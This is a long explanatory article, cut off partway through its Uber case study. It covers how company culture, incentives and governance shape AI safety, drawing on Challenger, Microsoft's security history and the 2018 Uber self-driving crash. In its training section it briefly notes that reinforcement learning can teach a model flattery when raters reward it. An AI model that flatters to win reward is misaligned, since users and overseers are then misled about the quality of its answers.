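# How company culture and governance affect the quality and safety of AI models

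## How an organisation can affect the models it builds

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. These companies differ in who owns them, who can dismiss the chief executive, what earns an engineer a promotion, and what happens to a tester who reports a problem in the week of a launch. People who study accidents in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power have long held that such differences help determine whether a complex product is safe. It is harder to tell how much they affect the quality and safety of AI models, because the companies also differ in computing power, data, talent and the competition they face.

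Organisational culture is the shared habits and expectations from which staff learn what the company rewards, tolerates and punishes, regardless of the written rules. Safety culture is the part of it that shapes how people look for risks, report them and act on them. Incentives are what a person stands to gain or lose by a course of action, including pay, promotion, standing among colleagues and, for AI researchers, a share of scarce computing power. Governance is the formal system that determines who owns the company, who can appoint or remove its leaders, and who can approve or stop a decision. A public benefit corporation, for example, is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Culture can conflict with governance, as when a charter gives a safety committee the power to block a release but all the staff understand that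 the committee will never use it.

Three outcomes also need to be assessed separately: model quality, safety testing and company decisions. Model quality is how well a model does what its users need, including how reliable and honest it is, rather than its score on any one test. Safety testing is the work of finding out what harm a model could do, and it varies in thoroughness. Decisions, especially the decision to launch, can be sound or unsound given what the company knew at the time. The model alone is not enough to judge a company's testing or decisions. A company can skip most of its testing and still release a harmless model, through luck or because the model was too weak to do damage. It can also test carefully, find a serious fault and launch anyway.

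### From training to release

Details vary between companies, but staff usually start by gathering a very large body of text, code and images, cleaning it, and choosing what to leave out. They then train the model, using software that adjusts billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts the next piece of text well. At this point the model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions.

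A further round of training adjusts the model's behaviour. Staff show the model example answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well on a measure the staff choose. The measure might be a human rater's preference, another model's rating or whether code passes its tests. The choice matters a great deal because the model learns to produce whatever the measure rewards, including flattery if raters like it.

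The next stage is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which a company may run before or after release. Some evaluations measure skill at mathematics or programming, while others check whether the model will help a user attack a computer network. Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy saying which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some also bring in a third-party evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or checks its safety practice. The company then makes the launch decision, a term that covers both the decision to release a model or an update and the process behind it. After release, staff watch how people use the model and ship further updates. If something goes badly wrong, they may write a post-mortem, an account of what failed, why, and what they changed in response.

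People make choices at every stage of building a model, some of them under time pressure. Data staff decide how much checking is enough before an expensive training run starts. The team that adjusts the model's behaviour decides whether another round is worth a week's work. Testers decide which evaluations to drop. If they find a fault and colleagues retrain the model to fix it, the earlier results apply only to the old version, and somebody must decide whether to run the tests again. Outsiders seldom see how much time pressure there is at each stage, but there is reason to expect more of it near the end, because evaluation falls between a nearly finished model and a date that executives may already have promised. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, reports that when problems delay a technical project, organisations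 often make up the time by reducing safety margins.

### Split responsibility and lost information

No single person follows a model through all of this. The programmer Melvin Conway's *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) argues that organisations which design systems end up with designs that copy their own lines of communication. If two parts of a system have to fit together, the people who build them have to talk, or they are left guessing how the parts will fit. The software engineer Fred Brooks later named this idea Conway's law. The *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because, as Conway recalls, he had not proved his thesis, and the trade magazine *Datamation* published it instead.

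*How Do Committees Invent?* goes further, arguing that any way of dividing up the staff rules out some designs because "the necessary communication paths do not exist". Conway also explained why large projects are the most prone to this problem. The number of possible pairs of people in an organisation grows as roughly half the square of its size, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. A large organisation has to restrict who talks to whom or nobody would get any work done. Deadlines make the problem worse, because a manager who misses one without having used every available person looks negligent. The manager therefore adds people and delegates, even where a small team working on the whole problem would have produced something better.

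Taken literally, Conway's law fits an AI model rather poorly, because a neural network is not built in modules, one per team. But teams do divide up everything around the network: the data, the measure used in training, the tests, the filters and the final product. Suppose one team changes the training measure to make answers warmer and doesn't tell the evaluation team. The evaluators will run their usual tests, the model will pass, and the change will reach the public untested. Conway also argued from examples. Others later measured whether an organisation's structure predicts faults in its software, notably in a study of Windows Vista at Microsoft.

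### Fear of speaking up

Sometimes people have a way to report a problem but keep quiet. The opposite condition is psychological safety, which Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organisations at Harvard, defined in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as a belief shared by members of a team that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Her definition is the standard one. Admitting an error or asking for help is such a risk because either can make a person look incompetent to whoever decides on promotions.

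Edmondson had earlier studied how hospital teams handled mistakes with drugs. A nurse in one team told her that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" A company with thousands of staff may likewise have no single culture, since neighbouring teams can face quite different expectations. Counts of reported problems can also mislead, because a team that hides its errors will seem to make fewer than one that discusses them.

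In the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed and observed 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and talking about errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. A team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety. She argues that psychological safety helps performance indirectly, because people who feel safe raise problems that they can then fix. These are associations within one firm, and success may well also make a team feel safer. Later surveys have compared culture and results across many more organisations.

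Employees of AI companies can have legal as well as social reasons not to raise concerns. Some sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids present or former employees to criticise the company, and could face legal action if they break it. In 2024 several current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses the letter, notes that whistleblower law generally protects public-sector employees better than private-sector ones, while private companies build most of the large models.

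Staff can also report bad news to their superiors without anything improving as a result. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. Nobody in their account hid the finding, but the department responded by changing a core assumption in the model it used to measure the risk. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

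### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this sort of drift "normalisation of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a known departure from the rules because nothing bad has happened yet. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of its booster rockets. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

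Vaughan found in the archives that people had followed their procedures, though she had expected misconduct. Earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, and each time engineers studied the damage, applied a fix, and formally accepted the remaining risk before the next launch. But each review used the previous one's result as its standard, so the amount of damage considered acceptable grew over nine years without anyone deciding that it should.

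The warnings were also easy to misread as they arrived. In *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares *Challenger* with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, Vaughan sorts them by how they looked to engineers at the time. Some were mixed, as when a flight with damage was followed by one with less, which suggested that the fix had worked. Others seemed too unusual to recur, and some recurred so often that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA halted flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but put the schedule first when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be surviving it.

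NASA's Flight Readiness Review was meant to catch problems like the O-ring flaw that destroyed Challenger. It had four tiers, was adversarial by design, and was open to all. It failed because the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, and each tier built on the conclusions of the one below. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the O-rings, but the structure of the organisation kept the people in charge of oversight from seeing how serious the problem was. The internal safety office depended on NASA for its money and authority, and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited too rarely. An AI company's review board that reads a two-page summary from the team that built the model is in much the same position, and so is a third-party evaluator with a few days' access.

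The engineers' reasoning had some merit, because a run of uneventful flights is evidence of safety. A company that has released ten models without incident has also learned something from that record. But the record may not cover the next case. NASA had no flight data for temperatures as low as 36°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch. A new AI model is meant to be more capable than its predecessors, so their clean record may only partly apply to it.

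### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Staff who communicate freely, without fear, and hold to their standards may still neglect safety work if other work is better rewarded. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed a theory of incentives for people who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters think teachers would work harder, but critics expect them to stop teaching curiosity and clear writing and teach only what the test covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers in 1989.

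A small version of the model shows the mechanism. Let e1 be the effort an employee puts into a well-measured task, say raising a benchmark score, and e2 the effort on a poorly measured one, say searching for harmful behaviour that no existing test covers. The rewards per unit of effort are b1 and b2, which can include praise and promotion as well as money. Suppose that the effort costs the employee

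(e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more tiring than the last. The term with k ties the tasks together: when k is positive, work on one makes work on the other costlier, as it will for anyone with a limited working week. The employee keeps adding effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more:

b1 = e1 + k·e2 and b2 = e2 + k·e1

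Solving the two equations gives e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²), as long as k is between zero and one and neither effort is negative. The rule that reward equals marginal cost comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom. The cost formula and the numbers below, which use k = 0.5 and hold b2 at 0.3, are only an illustration.

| Reward for the measured task (b1) | Effort on it (e1) | Effort on the poorly measured task (e2) | Total effort |
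|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.533 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |

Effort on the poorly measured task fell to zero even though the reward for it hadn't changed. Total effort rose, so a manager watching hours and benchmark scores would conclude that the new bonus was working. To keep e2 at 0.133 after raising b1 to 0.6, the company would have to raise b2 to 0.4, but it would struggle to pay accurately for work it cannot measure well.

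The argument depends on the sign of k. If work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative, and a bigger reward for benchmark scores would also increase safety work. That could happen where benchmark and safety testing share the same tools. The model therefore predicts safety work to be neglected only where the two tasks compete, and whether they compete in a given company is an empirical question.

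In one case that Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and care is essential to the result. If punctuality and care compete for the builder's attention, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. Similar reasoning could apply to a bonus tied to a model's launch date. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. For an AI company, that is an argument for a separate safety team on different terms of pay. Conway's reasoning is an argument against one, because a separate team adds a boundary that information has to cross. A company that sets up a separate safety team therefore has to work harder to keep information moving between teams.

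### What culture can and cannot do

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install to fix these problems. In their account, culture affects which safety actions are available, intelligible and legitimate, but does not ensure that anyone takes them. A good culture in an airline lets a junior pilot override a senior one, but the override holds only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. The Morton Thiokol engineers spoke up, but their warning did not determine the decision. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again the night before a launch.

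One example of an advance agreement is the error budget, which is central to Site Reliability Engineering, the discipline large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and once it has reached that limit, its team postpones new features. Leaders can usually overrule the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a post-mortem.

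Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, take this as proof that the rules of safety engineering apply to software too. But outages are frequent and easy to count, and Kroll and colleagues concede that firms accept error budgets partly because outages are bad for business. The most serious AI risks are different, as David Manheim explains in a preprint on building a culture of safety for AI. Many are rare, lie in the future or fall on people outside the company, so staff do not get the regular reminders that keep a surgeon or a pilot careful. Safety cultures in other fields grew around routines such as checklists, which suit familiar hazards better than new ones. People in AI do not agree on what the main risks are. They also bring habits from academia, where few researchers worry about the consequences of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

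Manheim wants a safety culture despite these obstacles because he thinks the other tools depend on it. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but they turn into box-ticking where people do not, as they did at car companies that cheated on emissions tests. Companies' published commitments are still weak on culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 providers 10% or less for risk culture. Manheim's view is closer to that of Kroll and colleagues than it first appears, since both hold that procedures are empty without commitment, though Kroll and colleagues add that people also need authority for their commitment to have much effect.

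### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Much of the evidence for these mechanisms lacks a comparison with organisations that had no accident. Kroll and colleagues drew their lessons mainly from disasters, and investigators of a disaster nearly always find haste, ignored memos and muddled responsibility. They would probably find the same in many organisations that never had an accident, but nobody investigates those. Accidents also tend to have several causes, so it rarely makes sense to ask whether the organisation was *the* cause.

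Two questions help establish whether an organisation affected a model. The first is whether a documented path connects the organisation to the outcome, through dated messages, test records, minutes or testimony that show who knew what, who decided, and how the decision reached the model, the testing or the launch. An unhappy workplace and a disappointing model in the same year are not enough. The second is whether a different organisation with the same technology and rivals would have acted differently. This cannot be tested directly, but evidence can include a member of staff proposing an alternative at the time, a competitor under equal pressure choosing it, or the company itself behaving differently after changing its rules. If no tester could have found the fault with the methods available at the time, the organisation explains little of the outcome.

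*Challenger* easily passes the first question. On the second, NASA came close to running an experiment, because it changed the people but kept much of the structure. It moved or retired the managers responsible, and a presidential commission told it to create a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all safety work. Vaughan reports that NASA set up the office without that authority, and that local safety staff were still funded by the activities they oversaw. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, foam struck *Columbia*'s wing at launch, and seven more people died. Engineers had seen and accepted this kind of damage for years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had failed to speak up. New people had repeated the mistake within the old structure, which suggests that the structure mattered. This is not proof, because the White House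 and Congress had meanwhile made budget and policy decisions that undid some of NASA's reforms, and a better-designed safety office would have faced those decisions too.

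## Microsoft: organisation, defects and security from 2002 to 2026

Microsoft's record is longer than NASA's and more mixed. In 2002, its leaders put security ahead of new features. Researchers later measured how the organisation of Microsoft's engineers related to faults in Windows. In 2024, a US government panel concluded that the company had drifted away from that emphasis on security.

### The security push of 2002

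Around 2001, malicious programs including Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" spread through computers running Microsoft's software. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says those attacks led Bill Gates to email the whole company on January 15, 2002. Gates was then chairman and chief software architect, as Fisher reported in *Gates* (2002), and Steve Ballmer was chief executive.

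Gates set a goal he called Trustworthy Computing, meaning software as dependable as electricity, water or the telephone. He told staff that when adding a feature competed with fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". His reasons were partly commercial. Microsoft was betting on .NET, a platform for internet services, and he warned that people would not use the company's other work unless its software was trustworthy. The full text of his message, printed in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), also lists availability as an aim alongside security and privacy, and Gates wanted to end system outages.

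Outsiders had reason to doubt Gates. The Register mocked him for citing the email program Outlook as a success story, since Microsoft had made a simple fix to it only after years of public embarrassment. Cherry's *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002) noted that the memo began the company's third security initiative in a year, but gave this one better odds because it came from the top executive. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) pointed out that progress on trustworthiness is harder to measure than progress on speed or features. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that staff will neglect tasks that are hard to measure in this way.

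Microsoft then interrupted development for security training, which is better evidence of a priority than a memo. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide citing the *New York Times*, 7,000 programmers were to put development aside for February 2002 and train in security. If all of them did, the training took about 580 person-years. *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 2003) reported that development of Windows Server 2003 nearly halted during the training. When the product came out, Ballmer put the investment at $200 million. Staff had reviewed the code line by line and turned off dozens of features by default, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003).

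Microsoft turned its emergency security work into a routine process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Steve Lipner, who helped run the effort, recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that his group briefed senior leadership and got authorisation for the process about two years after the memo. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, a 2005 Microsoft paper by Lipner and Michael Howard, describes the process as it was becoming mandatory for any software that handled personal data, ran inside organisations or connected to the internet. Little was exempt besides some children's games. Engineers had to take security training every year. Each product team worked out in advance how an attacker might break its software, then reviewed the code and tested it with malformed input.

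Before release, a central team from outside the product group carried out a Final Security Review, which for major products included trying to break into the software. Lipner and Howard thought such late testing was a poor way to make software secure. If the reviewers found many holes, Lipner and Howard wanted the product team to redo the earlier work, because patching the holes and shipping would leave the causes in place.

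Microsoft then reported far fewer flaws in its products. By its count, Windows Server 2003 needed 9 security bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000. In an interview published by Microsoft, Howard said that critical or important vulnerabilities fell by 63% over the first year. The company later estimated that Windows Vista was on track to have about half as many vulnerabilities as its predecessor, Windows XP Service Pack 2, despite having more code, and credited the new process.

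However, Microsoft did the counting itself. Its *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that staff had to re-rate the old Windows 2000 bulletins to make the comparison, because the "important" rating did not exist when Windows 2000 came out. Lipner and Howard called it premature to claim conclusively that the process worked. Their best evidence is a specific change that the policy made to the product. The Final Security Review changed which features Windows Server 2003 switched on by default, giving up some convenience for security as the memo asked. In two years, the product's web server needed only one bulletin, for a component that customers had to install themselves.

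### Organisation and faults in Windows Vista

The security push applied to every Windows team, so it can't be used to compare teams organised differently. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili made that comparison for Windows Vista in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008). They started from Conway's law and asked whether organisation also predicts failures. Nagappan and Murphy worked at Microsoft Research, which is separate from the Windows group, and Basili worked at the University of Maryland.

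They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the operating system, built from more than 50 million lines of code. They used Microsoft's records to find who had edited the code for each binary, and its staff database to find whom those engineers reported to. From this they calculated eight measures. They illustrated the measures with an imaginary company of 100 people in three divisions, whose engineers had edited one binary 250 times.

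| Measure | Value in the example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Current engineers who have edited the binary | 32 | More people means harder coordination and more faults |
| Engineers who edited it and have since left | 0 | More departures means more lost knowledge |
| Number of edits | 250 | More edits means less stable code |
| Depth in the hierarchy of the "owner", the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits | 2 levels below a division head | Deeper ownership means clearer responsibility |
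| Owner's staff as a share of their division | 7 of 30 | A smaller share means more local control |
| Share of edits made by the owner's division | 200 of 250 | A larger share means a common culture and fewer mismatches |
| Share of the editing engineers who report to the owner | 5 of 32 | A larger share means less misunderstanding |
| Divisions that each made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | More divisions means weaker ownership |

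They combined the measures by logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(failure-prone) = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = c + a1·X1 + a2·X2 + … + a8·X8

Each X is one of the eight measures, and the constant c and the weights a1 to a8 are the regression values that best fit binaries whose failure record is already known. A binary counted as failure-prone if its failures in the six months after release reached a statistical threshold. Nagappan and colleagues fitted the model to a random two-thirds of the binaries (2,268) and then applied it to the other 1,136, classifying a binary as failure-prone if P exceeded 0.5. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

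The researchers judged the predictions by precision, the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall, the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. They then built five other models for comparison from the measures software engineers normally use.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
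| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between pieces of code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

On these figures, the organisational model would correctly flag 84 of every 100 failure-prone binaries and raise about 13 false alarms. The churn model, the next best overall, would catch 80 and raise about 22. The test coverage model was nearly as precise as the organisational model but missed almost half of the failure-prone binaries. The organisational model outperformed the models based on the code even though it used no information about the code's content.

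The records also showed that few engineers brought experience of a binary from one release to the next. A binary carried over from earlier versions of Windows had on average 31 engineers working on it for Vista, but only two of them had worked on it for Windows Server 2003.

These results do not show that reorganising the engineers would have prevented failures. Causation could run the other way, since a difficult or badly built component needs more people, and managers may bring in engineers from other divisions to rescue it. Their edits before release would then count in the organisational measures. If difficulty were the real cause, the code complexity model should have reflected some of that difficulty. It predicted failures less accurately than the organisational model, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Nagappan and colleagues compared the models separately and did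 not test whether organisation still mattered among equally complex binaries. One of their eight organisational measures, the number of edits, also appears in the churn model. Dropping any of the eight made the fit worse, but this does not show how much of the accuracy came from edits alone.

The study also provides little evidence about executive culture. Every engineer in it worked under the same executives and security rules, so comparing binaries could not reveal the effect of those rules. It counted failures in use generally and did not measure security separately. Managers could still use such a model to decide which components to test harder, whatever caused the failures.

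### The Exchange Online intrusion of 2023

By 2023 Microsoft was also running email for governments in its own data centres, through a service called Exchange Online. In May and June of that year, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, investigated and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

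The hackers used a stolen Microsoft key from 2016. Microsoft's identity system uses such keys to sign tokens, the digital passes that the email service accepts when someone logs in. With the key, the hackers could sign their own tokens. These should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let them open organisations' mailboxes too.

Providers normally replace, or "rotate", their signing keys so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this for its enterprise system but still did it by hand for consumer accounts. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The 2016 key was due for retirement in March 2021 but still worked two years later.

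The Cyber Safety Review Board treated the halt to key rotation as a troubling example of how Microsoft set its priorities. The halt fits the pattern of rewarding what is easy to measure, because customers notice an outage within minutes but see no problem with an old key unless someone steals it. In his memo, Gates had asked for both availability and security but gave no rule for resolving conflicts between them. The halt also resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, since it lasted about two years while nothing visibly went wrong. That comparison is limited because the Board did not name the people who made the decision or say in its report whether any colleague objected.

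Other decisions by Microsoft made the intrusion easier to carry out or harder to detect. At customers' request, it built a shared list of consumer and enterprise keys, but it did not properly update the software that had to tell them apart. This flaw let a consumer key open enterprise mail. Microsoft also sold the most useful access logs only as part of a premium service. The State Department had bought that service and discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through an alarm it had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi".

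Microsoft was also slow to disclose bad news. In September 2023 it published a blog post naming the probable source of the stolen key, a file saved when a system crashed. Its investigators soon realised that they had not found any such file containing the key. Microsoft admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because the post had left customers thinking that Microsoft knew how the key was stolen and had fixed the problem. Microsoft still did not know how the key was stolen when the Board finished its review.

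The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It said that any one failing might be understandable, but that together they showed Microsoft had put too little weight on security investment and risk management. It quoted Gates's 2002 memo, wrongly calling him the chief executive at the time, and said that Microsoft had drifted from it.

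Unlike most accident reports, the Cyber Safety Review Board's report also examined competitors. After a 2009 Chinese hacking campaign known as Operation Aurora, Google redesigned its identity system to record many of the credentials it issued, so that it could recognise forgeries, and automated key rotation where it could. Amazon and Oracle had other designs that limited what a thief could do with a stolen credential. Companies selling similar services and facing similar attackers had therefore made different choices. The comparison is limited because the Board learned about the rivals' systems largely from the rivals, and Google had rebuilt its own after being hacked. There is good evidence that Microsoft could have had better controls, but the Board's view that a poor culture explains their absence is an inference from the pattern of decisions.

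The Board made 25 recommendations. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reform with dates and to hold leaders at every level accountable for it. It also suggested that they consider prioritising security work over new cloud features until security had substantially improved, much as Microsoft had done in 2002. It wanted all cloud providers to rotate keys automatically, stop charging extra for security logs and promptly correct false public statements.

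### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board finished its work. In May 2024 it said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against its security plans. By April 2025 every employee also had a security priority tied to performance reviews, and 99% had completed mandatory training, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*.

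The programme had 28 objectives by then, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, which would make it more than fifty times as large as the month of training in 2002. But Microsoft did not halt development of its main products this time, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's claim to the largest security effort in history for that reason. The article also says Microsoft was rushing to add AI across its products at the time.

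By April 2025 Microsoft had added more than 200 ways of detecting threats and dealt with 180 vulnerabilities in cloud and AI products, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported adding more than 50 further detection methods and spending over $17 million to encourage responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities. Microsoft's latest summary, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives at their target, three nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the other ten are less advanced, more than two and a half years after the programme began.

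Microsoft produced these figures, and nearly all of them measure effort or coverage. They don't show whether attackers now find it harder to get in. Intrusions continued. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence had read senior corporate email, and it later found that the group had also reached source code. This intrusion came too soon after the programme's launch to be a fair test of it. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were attacking customers' own servers through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The programme had been running for well over a year by then, though the security of software on customers' servers depends partly on how quickly they install fixes.

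### Leaders, attackers and products

The case that leadership changed results is strongest for 2002. Lipner and Howard thought the security pushes, which disrupted product plans and schedules, would have been much harder without active support from top management. Only senior executives could have stopped Windows development for a month. Changes among attackers do not easily explain the improvement, because people were probably searching harder for flaws after the worms, which should have raised the number found in the newer product. It is less clear how much credit Gates deserves. After the worms, customers were losing patience and .NET was at stake, so another leader under the same pressure might well have done the same.

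The Security Development Lifecycle required a review before each product shipped, but by 2023 the product was a cloud service with no single release date. Microsoft had designed its consumer identity system more than twenty years earlier. When it later stopped rotating the system's keys, it changed how staff operated the system, which would not obviously have triggered a Final Security Review. An AI company can miss problems in the same way if it tests a model carefully before launch and then keeps adjusting the filters and instructions around it.

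The attackers account for less of the failure. Investigators had linked the same hackers to attacks on identity systems in 2009 and 2011, so the threat was more than a decade old. It had also reached Microsoft's rivals, some of which had redesigned their systems in response. Microsoft's size made it an attractive target and left it with more old technology to replace. This may explain some of the delay, but it hardly explains why nobody built an alert.

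The effect of executive pay is the hardest to establish. The new bonuses, a huge engineering programme and public criticism from the government all arrived within about a year, so even a clear fall in intrusions would not show that the bonuses had worked. A rise would not show that they had failed either, because attackers adapt to each new defence, as Microsoft points out. Paying leaders for meeting milestones that their own company defines could also encourage them to choose easy ones. The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed a more direct check. The US cybersecurity agency would ask the major cloud providers every year which protections they used, then publish the answers and the names of any providers that refused to answer.

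## Uber: the self-driving car death of 2018

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. On March 18, 2018, one of the group's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the crash partly on Uber's safety culture in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB could trace how some of Uber's decisions affected the last six seconds before the collision, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board had to infer Microsoft's culture from a pattern of decisions.

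### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was doing about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
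| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ended; sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

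The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its type and its previous positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It therefore tracked her across the road for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

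Once the software detected an emergency, it was programmed to hold off braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber told the NTSB that this was because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether within Uber's braking limits, not just to make the collision less severe.

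The car covered about 60 feet during that second, and Uber had also limited how hard and how quickly it could brake. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. Reaching the cap would take 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, and impact was 1.2 seconds away. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once within these limits would have cut the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which by the same calculation would have cut the impact speed to the low 20s.

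The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber designed its system to switch this off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in showing that its system worked, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided hitting it or slowed sharply.

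The operator could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, but the operator was looking down until about a second before impact. Video from inside the car showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and phone records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

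### Uber's decisions before the crash

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to the driver, reasoning that a new tablet had made the recording simpler. The change let Uber run more cars, but the NTSB found that it also gave the driver more to do, including occasionally glancing at the tablet, and removed a colleague who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. By contrast, Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators.

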